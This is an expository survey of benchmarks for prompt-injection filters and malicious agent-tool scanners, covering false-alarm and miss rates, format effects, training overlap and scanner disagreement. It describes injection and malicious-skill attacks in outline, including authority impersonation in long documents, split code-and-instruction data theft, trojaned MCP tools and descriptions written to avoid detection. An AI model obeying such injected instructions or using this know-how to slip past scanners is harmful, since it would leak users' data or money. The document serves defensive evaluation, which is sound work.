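*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a widely used set of 339 harmless sentences containing words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests. Li and Liu removed poor candidate words with the help of GPT-4o-mini and three human raters. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one of the remaining words, 113 with two and 113 with three. All four open filters that Li and Liu tested wrongly flagged at least 40% of the sentences.

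Some newer models raise far fewer false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none. These models screen for unsafe content in general, so their low false-alarm rates are not evidence that they would catch an injection.

NotInject is also a weak test of Li and Liu's own filter, InjecGuard, because they trained the filter on sentences made in much the same way. To reduce its false alarms, they found words that the filter wrongly treated as attacks, had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing them, and added these to the training data. InjecGuard's average accuracy across attacks, ordinary text and NotInject was above 83%. But PIGuard, which gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input that Liu tried, flagged 29.5% of the clean AgentDojo outputs.

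PIDS-Bench shows how far such training can fail to carry over. Shire and Kim assembled 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics. They selected 872 by topic from three public collections and wrote the other 600 themselves, on themes such as security education and role-play. To check the labels, two people independently judged a sample of 200 and agreed in 199 cases on whether the prompt was harmless.

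Shire and Kim then retrained two filters with 419 extra harmless examples in the style of the prompts they had written. The table shows false-alarm rates averaged over five training runs.

| Filter and harmless prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, written for the test | 48.4% | 1.2% |
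| DistilBERT, from public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

After retraining, DeBERTa's rate on the public prompts barely changed, and DistilBERT's fall was too inconsistent between training runs to be reliable. Varying the number of extra examples from 100 to 419 made no clear difference. A tester with only the specially written prompts would have concluded that retraining had solved the problem. Shire and Kim did not test whether extra examples from the public collections would have worked better.

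Averaging the two kinds of prompt can be misleading even without retraining. ProtectAI's overall false-alarm rate of 21.6% on this set combines 8.3% on the public prompts with 41.0% on the written ones. The written prompts were designed to be hard for the filter, so neither the 41.0% nor the average predicts how often the filter would interrupt a typical user.

### Disguise, subject, format and goal

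PIDS-Bench also includes 405 attacks disguised with character tricks, such as digits in place of letters or invisible characters. The DeBERTa filter detected 98.7% of them, but its training data contained the same tricks. Detection rates on disguised attacks also need to be compared with rates on plain ones. Prompt Guard 2 detected only 32% of the disguised attacks, but it detected 37% of the attacks in the main test set, so the disguises explain little of its weakness.

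To test changes of subject, Shire and Kim used 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks in each of four fields: medicine, law, finance and programming. DistilBERT's overall F1 of 0.89 doesn't show how much its errors varied by field. In programming, it detected 43.5% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. In law, it detected 99.2% of attacks but flagged about 25% of harmless texts, with large differences between training runs.

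Shire and Kim also changed the structure of prompts while leaving their meaning mostly intact. They used harmless prompts from the hard set, 38% of which DeBERTa flagged without any changes. It flagged 72% of the harmless prompts after they wrapped them in JSON, 80% after they padded them with other text, and 92% after they added an opening that looked like a system prompt. JSON wrapping alone roughly doubled the false-alarm rate, which is a concern for agents because their tools often return JSON.

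Liu found that changing the format of test inputs could also improve a filter's results. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and left its detection rate at about 74%. Even without the field names, though, PIGuard detected only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections when its threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text. Changing this label from "other" to "tool_result" cut Sheltron's false-alarm rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%, so a tester who used the wrong label might have rejected a useful filter.

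A filter's detection rate can also depend on the attacker's goal. All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also has attacks that request an unrelated, harmless task and attacks that change the form of the answer, for example by requesting it in code. PIGuard detected 93% of the unrelated requests, the next best filter detected 39%, and no other filter or judge detected more than 20%. The Qwen judge detected 61% of one group of code attacks but only 1% of the attacks on the form of the answer, possibly because its prompt covered only unrequested actions and tasks.

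A low average on BIPIA therefore does not necessarily rule out a filter for the bill-paying assistant. An email that makes the assistant transfer money does much more harm than one that makes it write a poem, so the tester should look at the detection rate for the most harmful attack goals.

### Long documents

Most of the texts in these tests are short. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead tested nine detection methods on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). It covers four tasks: reviewing papers, screening CVs, reviewing code and summarising email threads. Each task has 100 documents generated by GPT-5 and a second set of real ones, such as rejected conference papers and emails from Enron.

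The attacker in these tests impersonates someone in authority. In a paper, for example, the attacker plants a message, supposedly from the conference organisers, that demands a high score. The table gives the range of results across the four sets of generated documents.

| Filter | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0–4% | 37–98% |
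| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 100% |

Results on the real documents were similar. Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 46% and 100% of the harmless ones, but under 1% of harmless tool outputs in the study of fifteen filters. It also flagged at most 0.3% of short passages from emails, web pages and software documentation, so subject matter is unlikely to be the main reason for the higher rates on the real documents.

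Splitting documents into segments doesn't easily explain the difference either. If a filter checks each segment separately and flags the document when any segment looks suspicious, each added segment raises the chance of a false alarm. But with 20 segments and independent errors, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per segment would give only about 6% per document. The two studies may have fed text to the filter in different ways, and neither isolates the effect of length on false alarms.

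Liu and colleagues tested how input length affects PromptLocate, which finds suspected injections and removes them. They kept the input paper, attack and model the same and varied only how much of the paper they included. The attack success rate was 13% with only the abstract, 19% with two more sections and 45% with the full paper.

In tests of detection methods on documents split into segments of different sizes, smaller segments generally meant fewer missed attacks but more false alarms, and no size gave a good balance. Cutting a document short is worse, because a filter that reads only the first 512 tokens cannot detect an attack later in the document.

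With 100 documents per set, the 95% intervals extend up to about 10 percentage points either way, which is small compared with most of these differences. But LongPIBench contains no agents or tool calls, and its filter tests use a single style of attack. The results are a good reason to test long documents separately, but a developer can't use them to predict the rate for a particular agent's attachments.

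### Building a test set for one agent

Together, these studies suggest the following procedure, using the bill-paying assistant as the example.

1. **Collect the agent's own harmless outputs.** The tester runs typical tasks in test accounts and saves what each tool returns, in the exact format that the filter will receive. The collection should include error messages, empty results and long attachments. Real users' outputs are more representative, but someone has to check them for private data and genuine attacks.

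2. **Add hard harmless cases.** For the assistant, these might include a bank's warning about phishing or a supplier's request to disregard an earlier invoice. At least some should come from real correspondence, because a filter's developers may have trained it on invented examples much like the tester's own. The real and invented cases should stay in separate sets.

3. **Plant attacks and replay the same calls.** The attacks belong in fields that outsiders can write, such as email bodies, event descriptions and payment references. The tester can then label the outputs by comparing them with a clean run, as in Liu's study. Clocks and randomly generated codes have to be fixed first, or harmless outputs will differ too. It is also worth reading a sample of the injected outputs, since a tool may have cut the attack short.

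4. **Vary the goal and format of the attacks.** The set should cover money transfers, leaked data and misleading answers, with both blunt commands and ordinary-sounding requests. The same attacks should appear in short records and long documents, and near the beginning, middle and end. Changing one feature at a time makes it easier to see which one caused a failure.

5. **Search for training overlap.** The tester should look for copies of both the attacks and the harmless documents in the filter's training data, then check whether it contains other material from the same source or generator. If the developer does not publish the data, texts written after the filter's release are safer. Liu used similar reasoning for one of the judges, whose training data ended six months before AgentDojo came out. It still detected 55.3% of AgentDojo's injections, so it could not have memorised them.

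6. **Report each set separately.** The report should give the false-alarm rate on everyday outputs, the rate on hard harmless cases, and the detection rate for each goal and format. All of these should use one threshold, set in advance, because the deployed filter will normally have only one. Liu set a different threshold for each benchmark, an advantage that a deployed filter would not have.

The last step matters because large test sets can outweigh small ones in a combined total. BIPIA supplied more than five times as many attacks as AgentDojo, so pooling PIGuard's results on the two would give a detection rate of 81%, far from its rate on either.

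All of these are fixed attacks, so the detection rates are likely to be higher than against someone who revises an attack until it gets past the filter.

### What public benchmarks are still good for

A developer's own test can overstate a filter's performance even more than a public one. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style. It had an F1 of 1.000 on synthetic documents that Munirathinam had created knowing what the detector measured. On 50 new documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased attacks, its F1 was zero.

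Public benchmarks let outsiders repeat a test and find this kind of mistake. Liu could explain PIGuard's score only because both BIPIA and PIGuard's training data were public. A vendor's private test might be closer to real use, but a buyer could not check the labels, look for training overlap or run a competitor's filter on the same data.

Benchmarks are also useful for drawing up a shortlist. The low correlation for detection is calculated across all fifteen filters, but a developer only needs to find a good one. Horizon-Labs's filter came first on both AgentDojo and τ-bench, so a developer using either would have made the same choice. Using BIPIA would have led to PIGuard instead, which suggests giving more weight to benchmarks made of tool outputs. False-alarm rates are especially helpful, since a filter that flags 30% of harmless outputs on one agent benchmark and 67% on another is a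 poor candidate for a third agent.

Finally, a fixed public test set lets testers compare versions of a filter over time. Shire and Kim publish checksums for PIDS-Bench so that later testers can confirm the files have not changed. However, developers can also train on public files, which may make the same score easier to reach with each new release.

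## Testing tool scanners on malicious and harmless tools

Prompt-injection filters are tested on single texts, but a tool scanner judges a whole package, which may contain a description, instructions, scripts and links to other software. Most scanners examine only some of these parts, so test results depend on which parts contain the attacks.

### Where an attack can sit and what a scanner can observe

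A malicious calendar add-on for the bill-paying assistant could steal invitations through instructions in its description, as in the earlier example, or through its code, in which case the description could look ordinary. An attack can also be split between the two. For example, the instructions might have the assistant save the calendar to a file, which a script that seems to make backups would then send to the attacker. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes split attacks in its tests because neither half needs to look fully malicious alone.

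A text scanner reads only the tool's name, description and instructions, so it cannot find malicious code. Code analysis examines the source without running it and can sometimes trace where data goes, but the source is unavailable when a tool runs on its developer's own server. Sandboxed execution runs the tool in an isolated environment with invented data and records which files, programs and network addresses it uses. This can show both halves of a split attack working together, but only if the attack happens during the run, and some tools may not act until a certain date or until they receive a real password.

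In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) had the same system of language models decide which of 140 skills were malicious, varying the evidence it received to measure what each kind added.

| Evidence | Malicious skills detected (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and code analysis | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and sandbox records | 63 | 5 |
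| All three | 68 | 5 |

Code analysis alone made the system flag skills less often, while the sandbox records improved both columns. Some of this improvement may come from the sandbox agent's judgement rather than from running the skills. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, which was told to skip harmful actions and record what it had skipped and why. The records therefore included a capable model's opinion of each skill, while smaller models made the final decision. Each skill ran only once, for at most five minutes.

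### How testers establish that a tool is malicious

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. They defined 13 malicious behaviours, such as stealing credentials, deleting the agent's memory and delaying its work. They had language models write 100 small standalone tools for each behaviour, 1,300 in total.

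Hu and colleagues accepted a tool only after running it in a controlled environment and observing the intended effect. A test server had to receive the invented data if the tool was meant to steal data, and the file had to be gone if the tool was meant to delete it. They also rejected tools whose code was too similar in structure to one they had already accepted.

Hu and colleagues then added the accepted code to 5,727 real tools from public directories. They ran 130 of the resulting "trojan" tools by hand, and every one kept its original function and also carried out the malicious behaviour. Another 4,846 real tools, from 1,147 code repositories, served as the harmless set.

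Verifying labels at runtime keeps broken attacks out of the test set. Otherwise, a scanner could be marked down for passing a tool that could not hurt anyone. But an observed effect does not make a tool malicious, since a file manager also deletes files. The check for one behaviour, poisoning the agent's stored data, was whether the tool had added a particular record to a small database. A scanner given only that code has little reason to treat it differently from an ordinary database tool, so some misses on the standalone tools may be due more to the test than to the scanner.

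MalSkillBench contains 3,944 malicious skills. Guo and colleagues generated 3,214 of them, found 703 in public registries and took 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. For comparison, they collected 4,000 harmless skills from among the most downloaded on ClawHub, a public registry.

Guo and colleagues checked each generated skill by loading it into a coding agent in a sandbox and giving the agent an ordinary request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. For attacks involving code, the evidence was mostly recorded system activity, such as a connection to the expected address. Injected instructions may change only what the agent writes, so the team mainly used a language model to judge those attacks.

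The judge also accepted skills whose instructions the agent had noticed and refused to follow. In those cases, the label means that the skill contains a recognisable attack, not that the attack worked. Two reviewers checked 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label, which by the rule of three suggests an error rate below about 1%. The six-minute limit on each run probably excluded attacks that act only after a delay, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well scanners detect them.

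### Miss rates for each behaviour

Hu and colleagues tested six scanners. VirusTotal runs a file through many antivirus engines, while Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns. The other three, from Cisco, Tencent and AntGroup, are made for agent tools and use language models in their analysis. Hu and colleagues also tested an any-scanner rule, which flags a tool if at least one of the six scanners flags it.

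VirusTotal missed at least 98% of the tools for every behaviour. The table shows the miss rates of Cisco's scanner and the any-scanner rule.

| Behaviour | Cisco, standalone | Cisco, trojan | Any scanner, standalone | Any scanner, trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the tool's inputs to an outside server | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Saves the inputs locally for later theft | 99% | 10% | 67% | 4% |
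| Sends local files to an outside server | 7% | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| Searches for credentials | 97% | 90% | 8% | 4% |
| Misuses credentials | 1% | 52% | 0% | 5% |
| Adds false records to a database | 100% | 100% | 10% | 3% |
| Deletes local files | 91% | 55% | 39% | 14% |
| Deletes database records | 100% | 79% | 12% | 13% |
| Downloads an outside program | 7% | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| Overloads the processor | 100% | 90% | 8% | 5% |
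| Overloads the graphics processor | 100% | 100% | 85% | 22% |
| Delays its response | 100% | 95% | 16% | 6% |
| Encrypts files | 100% | 95% | 76% | 0.5% |

Cisco's scanner missed 70% of the standalone tools overall, but the rate varied widely by behaviour. It missed at most 7% of the tools that contacted an outside service and at least 91% of the rest.

The scanner missed 99% of standalone tools that saved their inputs for later theft, but only 10% of the trojans that did so. It flagged fewer than 1% of harmless repositories, so the original code alone doesn't explain why it caught more of these trojans. Hu and colleagues suggest that malicious code can stand out more when the code around it has a different purpose. An email tool, for example, has no obvious need to keep a hidden copy of every message. The surrounding code doesn't always help, since the miss rate for misused credentials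 rose from 1% in standalone tools to 52% in trojans.

Bandit's results on trojans are much less convincing. Its overall miss rate fell from 41% on standalone tools to 14% on trojans, but it also flagged 63% of harmless repositories, so it would presumably have flagged many of the trojans before anyone added malicious code. A tester can check whether the malicious code triggered the flag by scanning each tool with and without it and counting how often the verdict switches from harmless to malicious.

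The any-scanner rule's 0.5% miss rate for trojans that encrypt files also might not hold for another attacker's code. The low rate comes from Semgrep, which missed 99% of the standalone tools with this behaviour and between 56% and 65% of the trojans with each of the other behaviours. One of Semgrep's rules may have matched something about the way this particular code was inserted.

### Why flagging on any alarm looks better than it is

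The next table gives false-alarm rates for the harmless repositories, in every category with at least 70 of them.

| Category | Repositories | Bandit | Tencent | AntGroup | Cisco | Any scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 224 | 58% | 35% | 28% | 0.4% | 61% |
| Development | 210 | 76% | 33% | 43% | 2% | 76% |
| Search | 164 | 52% | 39% | 33% | 0.6% | 53% |
| Cloud services | 124 | 63% | 41% | 38% | 0% | 73% |
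| Databases | 99 | 71% | 39% | 27% | 0% | 76% |
| Other | 85 | 51% | 34% | 31% | 1% | 51% |
| File systems | 75 | 68% | 43% | 55% | 0% | 73% |
| Communication | 70 | 61% | 47% | 26% | 0% | 66% |
| Web scraping | 70 | 56% | 40% | 49% | 0% | 59% |

The any-scanner rule flagged 753 of the 1,147 harmless repositories, or 66%. Some of these could have been malicious, so two of the researchers inspected 200 of them and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

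Adding a scanner to the rule can raise its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, but can't lower either. If the six scanners' false alarms had been independent, the rule would have flagged about 88% of harmless repositories. The actual figure is lower because the scanners often flagged the same ones. Bandit flagged 720 of the 753 harmless repositories that the rule flagged, and the other five scanners together added 33. This overlap in false alarms doesn't show how often the scanners miss the same attacks.

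The rule detected 89% of the malicious tools. Its accuracy (the share of all verdicts that were correct) was 81.4%, the highest in the study. But 86% of the items in the test were malicious, so a rule that flagged everything would have had an accuracy of 86.0%.

Accuracy depends on this mix. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the any-scanner rule would be about 62% accurate if half the items were malicious and 35% accurate if one in 100 were. Ranking the scanners by accuracy is also misleading. Cisco's scanner scored 44.7%, well below Bandit's 75.2%, because it missed most behaviours. But it flagged only seven harmless repositories and detected 86% of the trojans that sent their inputs to an outside server. A platform mainly worried about data theft would probably prefer it to the any-scanner rule.

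Requiring scanners to agree reduces both false alarms and detections. Guo and colleagues combined one of their two strongest scanners with a scanner for ordinary software packages and a defence against prompt injection. When all three had to flag a skill, the false-alarm rate fell to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but the detection rate was only about 36%.

### Malicious code and malicious instructions

Guo and colleagues ran twelve detectors on MalSkillBench, counting each of the two settings of the Cisco and Sentry scanners as a separate detector. In the table, "static" means the scanner ran without its language model.

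| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, static | 28.7% | 13.7% |
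| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor, static | 18.6% | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 21.5% |

Skill Security Scan flagged harmless skills more than twice as often as malicious ones. Of the three detectors with the highest detection rates, AI-Infra-Guard had the fewest false alarms, but it still flagged about one harmless skill in six.

Most detectors found malicious code more easily than malicious instructions. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99.2% of code injections and 74.8% of prompt injections. Cisco's scanner detected 96.5% and 83.1% with the language model, and 46.9% and 18.7% without it. AI-Infra-Guard and both versions of Cisco's scanner caught split attacks about as often as pure code attacks, or more often, probably because a split attack still ends with a script doing something visible.

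Some of the lowest detection rates were for instructions that make the agent put biased or false content in its answers. AI-Infra-Guard detected 35.8% of these, and Cisco's scanner detected 32.1% even when it used its language model. These attacks need no code, and harmless skills also tell an agent how to answer, so a scanner has to determine whether an instruction serves the skill's advertised purpose.

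Sentry's full scanner is an exception, detecting 97.6% of prompt injections. The paper's results contradict its abstract, which describes the strongest detector as collapsing on these attacks. But the scanner also wrongly flagged almost a quarter of popular harmless skills.

Hu and colleagues also tested Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and got very different results. It detected about 37% of the trojan tools and flagged 38% of the harmless repositories, so its alarms gave almost no indication of whether a tool was malicious. The two studies differ in the kind of package, the source of the harmless samples and possibly the language model behind the scanner, so the results of one are a poor guide to how the scanner performs in the other setting.

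### Scoring only attacks found in public registries

Skills that real attackers have published may not make the best test set, because scanners can score very differently on them than on a broader benchmark. VirusTotal's detection rate was 21.6% on the full MalSkillBench benchmark but 87.9% on the 703 skills in it that came from real attackers, which moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top. Snyk's scanner rose from 28.7% to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard fell from 86.6% to 74.0%.

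The published skills have little variety. Two accounts uploaded 81% of them, and 609 of the 703 deliver malware, mostly by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal detected 99.3% of these 609 but about 13 (14%) of the other 94. It detected one of the 15 that tried to gain extra privileges and three of the 33 that stole credentials.

VirusTotal may also have had an advantage, because Guo and colleagues found many of the skills through public security reports, which antivirus companies also read. Its detection rate on a new campaign could be much lower in the first few days, when most people would install the skill.

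Guo and colleagues chose how many skills of each type to generate, so the 21.6% reflects their choices and not how often attackers use each method. Neither total predicts the detection rate on future attacks. The rates for separate behaviours are more useful, because a platform can weight them by the attacks it expects and update the weights when attackers change their methods.

### Duplicates and unfamiliar sources

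A scanner trained on examples can also score well by recognising which source each example came from. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with skills from 13 public sources, including MalSkillBench. Removing copies that were identical or differed only in formatting reduced the malicious records from 8,414 to 7,539, and those from MalSkillBench from 3,944 to 3,430. Wang and colleagues also excluded 34 skills that were labelled malicious in one place and harmless in another. The final set had 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills.

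The study trained three simple text classifiers and split the data into training and test sets in three ways. The first split was random. The second kept malicious skills with a similar structure in the same set, so that a classifier could not train on one variant and be tested on another. The third used all the data from three sources only for testing.

The best classifier's macro-F1 was 0.932 on the random split, 0.916 when similar skills were kept on the same side of the train-test split, and 0.665 on the unfamiliar sources. Near-duplicates shared between training and test data therefore explain only a small part of the drop. On the unfamiliar sources, the classifier still detected 802 of 839 malicious skills (95.6%), but it also flagged 340 of 545 harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate rose from 9% on the random split to 62%, apparently because it had learned to treat an unfamiliar style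 as a sign of an attack.

Training on a more balanced set of examples lowered the false-alarm rate on the unfamiliar sources to 43%. The exact figures could change with other sources, because all 545 harmless skills in this test came from two collections, and one of them supplied 455.

*Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues, 2026) did not include such a test, and its three very different classifiers each separated malicious from harmless tool descriptions with an F1 of 100%. All the malicious descriptions came from one attack benchmark and all the harmless ones from public code repositories, so the classifiers could have succeeded by telling the two collections apart, as Fomin found with prompt collections. For one classifier, words such as "must" and "should" were among the strongest signs of an attack, but a harmless tool with strict instructions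 uses them too. The final test had only 48 malicious descriptions, and none of the classifiers examined any code.

Wang and colleagues also ran three existing scanners on skills from the unfamiliar sources. Cisco's scanner detected 2.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. The corresponding figures were 25.3% and 49.9% for SkillFortify, and 0% and 0.6% for SkillSpector. These figures probably understate what the products can do, because the scanners received only each skill's main instruction text, and SkillSpector ran without its language model.

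Results also depend on the rule for turning a scanner's findings into a verdict. Wang and colleagues counted a skill as flagged by Cisco's scanner only if the scanner reported a problem of high or critical severity. Truong-Le and colleagues, who chose their rule on separate development data, counted any alert. With that rule, the scanner detected 91% of their malicious skills and flagged 55% of the harmless ones. The two studies also tested different skills, so the rule can't account for the whole gap between their results, but a detection rate for Cisco's scanner means little unless the rule is reported with it.

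Counting alerts is a poor way to identify malicious skills. Truong-Le and colleagues tested a large public collection of malware rules, which raised an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one.

### Putting together a scanner test

A tester can start by listing the behaviours that would do the most harm. For the bill-paying assistant, these include leaking emails, changing a payee's account number and misusing bank credentials. The tester should confirm that each malicious sample produces its effect in a sandbox and that the tool's advertised purpose doesn't justify that effect. Samples whose instructions the agent refused to follow should go in a separate group. Attacks that need a delay or a special trigger should also have their own group, and the tester may have to set them off deliberately.

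The harmless samples should resemble the malicious ones in purpose, size and format. The best match for a trojan is the original tool without the added code. The harmless set should also include tools whose legitimate functions involve sensitive actions, such as a calendar add-on that uploads backups to the user's own account.

Before splitting the data, the tester should remove duplicates, group close variants and resolve conflicting labels. They should also keep at least one whole source out of training and threshold-setting. That source needs to contain both malicious and harmless tools, because with only one kind, the tester can't tell whether the scanner is reacting to the attack or to the source.

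The results should give the detection rate for each behaviour, the false-alarm rate for each category of tool, and the number of samples behind each figure. If a scanner catches all 15 tools that show a behaviour, the rule of three supports only the claim that its miss rate for that behaviour is below 20%. With separate rates, a platform can also recalculate precision for its own registry, where malicious tools are much rarer than in the test set and scanners often disagree.

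Evaluations should count failed scans separately. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a malicious-tool detection rate as the share of valid outputs that flag the malicious tool, and report rates from 0.3% to 31.4% for descriptions written to avoid detection. This definition leaves out scans that crash or return no usable verdict. If a platform publishes tools whose scans fail, any malicious ones among them will reach users, just like those the scanner passes.

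## Measuring tool vetting across a whole marketplace

A marketplace operator's catalogue contains thousands of tools written by strangers, and nobody knows which are malicious. The operator therefore can't calculate a scanner's detection rate or false-alarm rate directly, as it could with a labelled test set. It can still measure how often scanners agree, how many flags in a checked sample are correct, and how many malicious tools reviewers confirm per hour. To estimate how many malicious tools get through, it also has to plant known cases or examine tools that no scanner flagged.

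### How often scanners agree

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills, the latest version of each public skill on ClawHub at the end of May 2026. VirusTotal flagged 7.7% of them. A static scanner, which searches code and text for risky patterns, flagged 6.6%. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks mainly for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged 48.7%.

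At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 29,153 (81.9%) were flagged by only one scanner. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of all those scanned, were flagged by all three.

The 81.9% is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because SkillSpector flags far more skills than the other scanners. Even if SkillSpector had flagged everything VirusTotal flagged, and VirusTotal had flagged everything the static scanner flagged, SkillSpector would still have been the only scanner to flag 27,631 of the 32,856 flagged skills, or 84%.

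VirusTotal and the static scanner make a better comparison because they flag similar numbers of skills. Together they flagged 9,073 skills, but both flagged only 586 of them (6.5%). With the greatest possible overlap, that share would have been 85%.

Koc and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

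VirusTotal and SkillSpector gave the same verdict on 53.3% of skills. Two scanners flagging skills at random, at the same rates as these two, would agree on 51.1%. Kappa is therefore 0.022 / 0.489, or about 0.045, where 1 means full agreement. The highest kappa for any pair of scanners was 0.082.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh, another marketplace. Three came from outside companies and are used by skills.sh to check its listings. The other two were Cisco's scanner and a classifier based on GPT-5.3. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 (72%) were flagged by only one, and 33 were flagged by all five. The number flagged by every scanner can't be compared directly with ClawHub's, because adding a scanner can lower that number but never raise it.

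Agreement between two scanners can also depend on which scanner's flagged skills are the baseline. The GPT-5.3 classifier flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, but Cisco's scanner flagged only 10% of those that the classifier flagged, because the classifier flagged about three times as many skills.

### Different risks or different mistakes

Scanners may disagree because they look for different things. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-message skill that passes an access token to a script on the command line. Snyk's scanner reported unsafe handling of credentials and recommended blocking the skill. SkillSpector reported that the skill lacked warnings to the user, but passed it. Two other scanners passed it without mentioning the token.

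Gao and colleagues translated the findings of four scanners into a common list of mechanisms, such as running code or manipulating instructions, so that two names for the same problem would count as a match. Across 386 marketplace skills, 79.9% of the combinations of skill and mechanism still came from only one scanner. Differences in naming therefore don't explain most of the disagreement. But a finding that only one scanner reports could be a false alarm or a risk that the others missed, and agreement figures don't show which.

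The pattern of flags on ClawHub suggests that the scanners specialise. An automated reviewer called ClawScan gives each skill a final verdict. For each verdict, the table shows the share of skills that each scanner flagged.

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static scanner | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
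| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

VirusTotal mostly detects known malware in bundled files. SkillSpector often flags skills for what they can do. For example, it gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that openly copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the user's existing login. ClawScan rated the same skill clean, and both results are reasonable. An operator that acted only when the two scanners agreed would discard most of what each one contributes.

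### Why the registry's verdict is not ground truth

The table's 72.8% measures VirusTotal's agreement with ClawScan, not its detection rate. ClawScan's verdict came from GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of the skills, and GPT-5.5 receives the scanners' results as part of its input. If it tends to follow VirusTotal's alarms, the two will agree even when VirusTotal is wrong. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so its agreement with ClawScan may partly reflect similar ways of classifying skills.

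The verdict also covers more than attacks on the user. ClawScan classed one browser skill as malicious because it promotes ways to get around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. A marketplace can reasonably refuse to distribute such a skill, but a scanner that looks for credential theft hasn't failed if it passes the skill.

Koc and colleagues call these verdicts "silver" labels and warn against treating them as ground truth. They say people have independently confirmed some of the skills as malicious, but the first release doesn't include those human labels.

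Flag rates also vary between studies of the same registry. Holzbauer and colleagues, who collected their data around March 2026, report that VirusTotal failed 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. In the May data, VirusTotal flagged 8.0% of the skills for which it had a result. The registry had grown about fourfold, and the studies may have counted different statuses as failures. Neither rate measures the share of skills that were malicious.

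### Checking a sample of the flags

People can measure precision by checking a random sample of flagged tools, provided they decide beforehand what counts as confirmation. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) use a strict standard in *Agent Smith in Action*. Their system, SCAN-MCP, looks for flaws in non-malicious MCP servers, which offer tools to agents. One server has a tool that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, and another that writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to write a blocked command into a script, then use the first to run the script.

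Zha and colleagues separate three levels of evidence. A candidate is a plausible route from an attacker's input to a harmful action. A reported finding is a candidate with a proposed exploit and its expected effect. A finding is confirmed only when an analyst reproduces that effect in an isolated sandbox. They applied the same standard to five analysers on 100 servers.

| Analyser | Reported | Confirmed | Precision |
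|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |
| Language model alone | 126 | 64 | 50.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 191 | 70 | 36.6% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19.1% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The precision figures may be slightly too low, since some exploits went unconfirmed only because the analysts lacked a login or storage service that the server needed. Cisco's scanner checks whether a tool's code matches its description, so the small number of flaws it found in honest servers is weak evidence of how well it finds malicious servers.

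SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports across 10,121 servers. The sample behind the 82.7% figure doesn't closely resemble the whole collection, so using that figure to estimate about 22,400 real flaws would be unreliable. The sample had 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 overall, and attacks combining several tools made up 13% of its reports, compared with 31% overall. The total also counts reports rather than distinct defects, so one faulty function could appear several times.

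Filters that raise precision can also discard reports of real flaws. When Zha and colleagues removed SCAN-MCP's filters, the number of reports rose from 150 to 519 and precision fell to 32.4%, but analysts confirmed 44 more flaws, about one for every eight additional reports.

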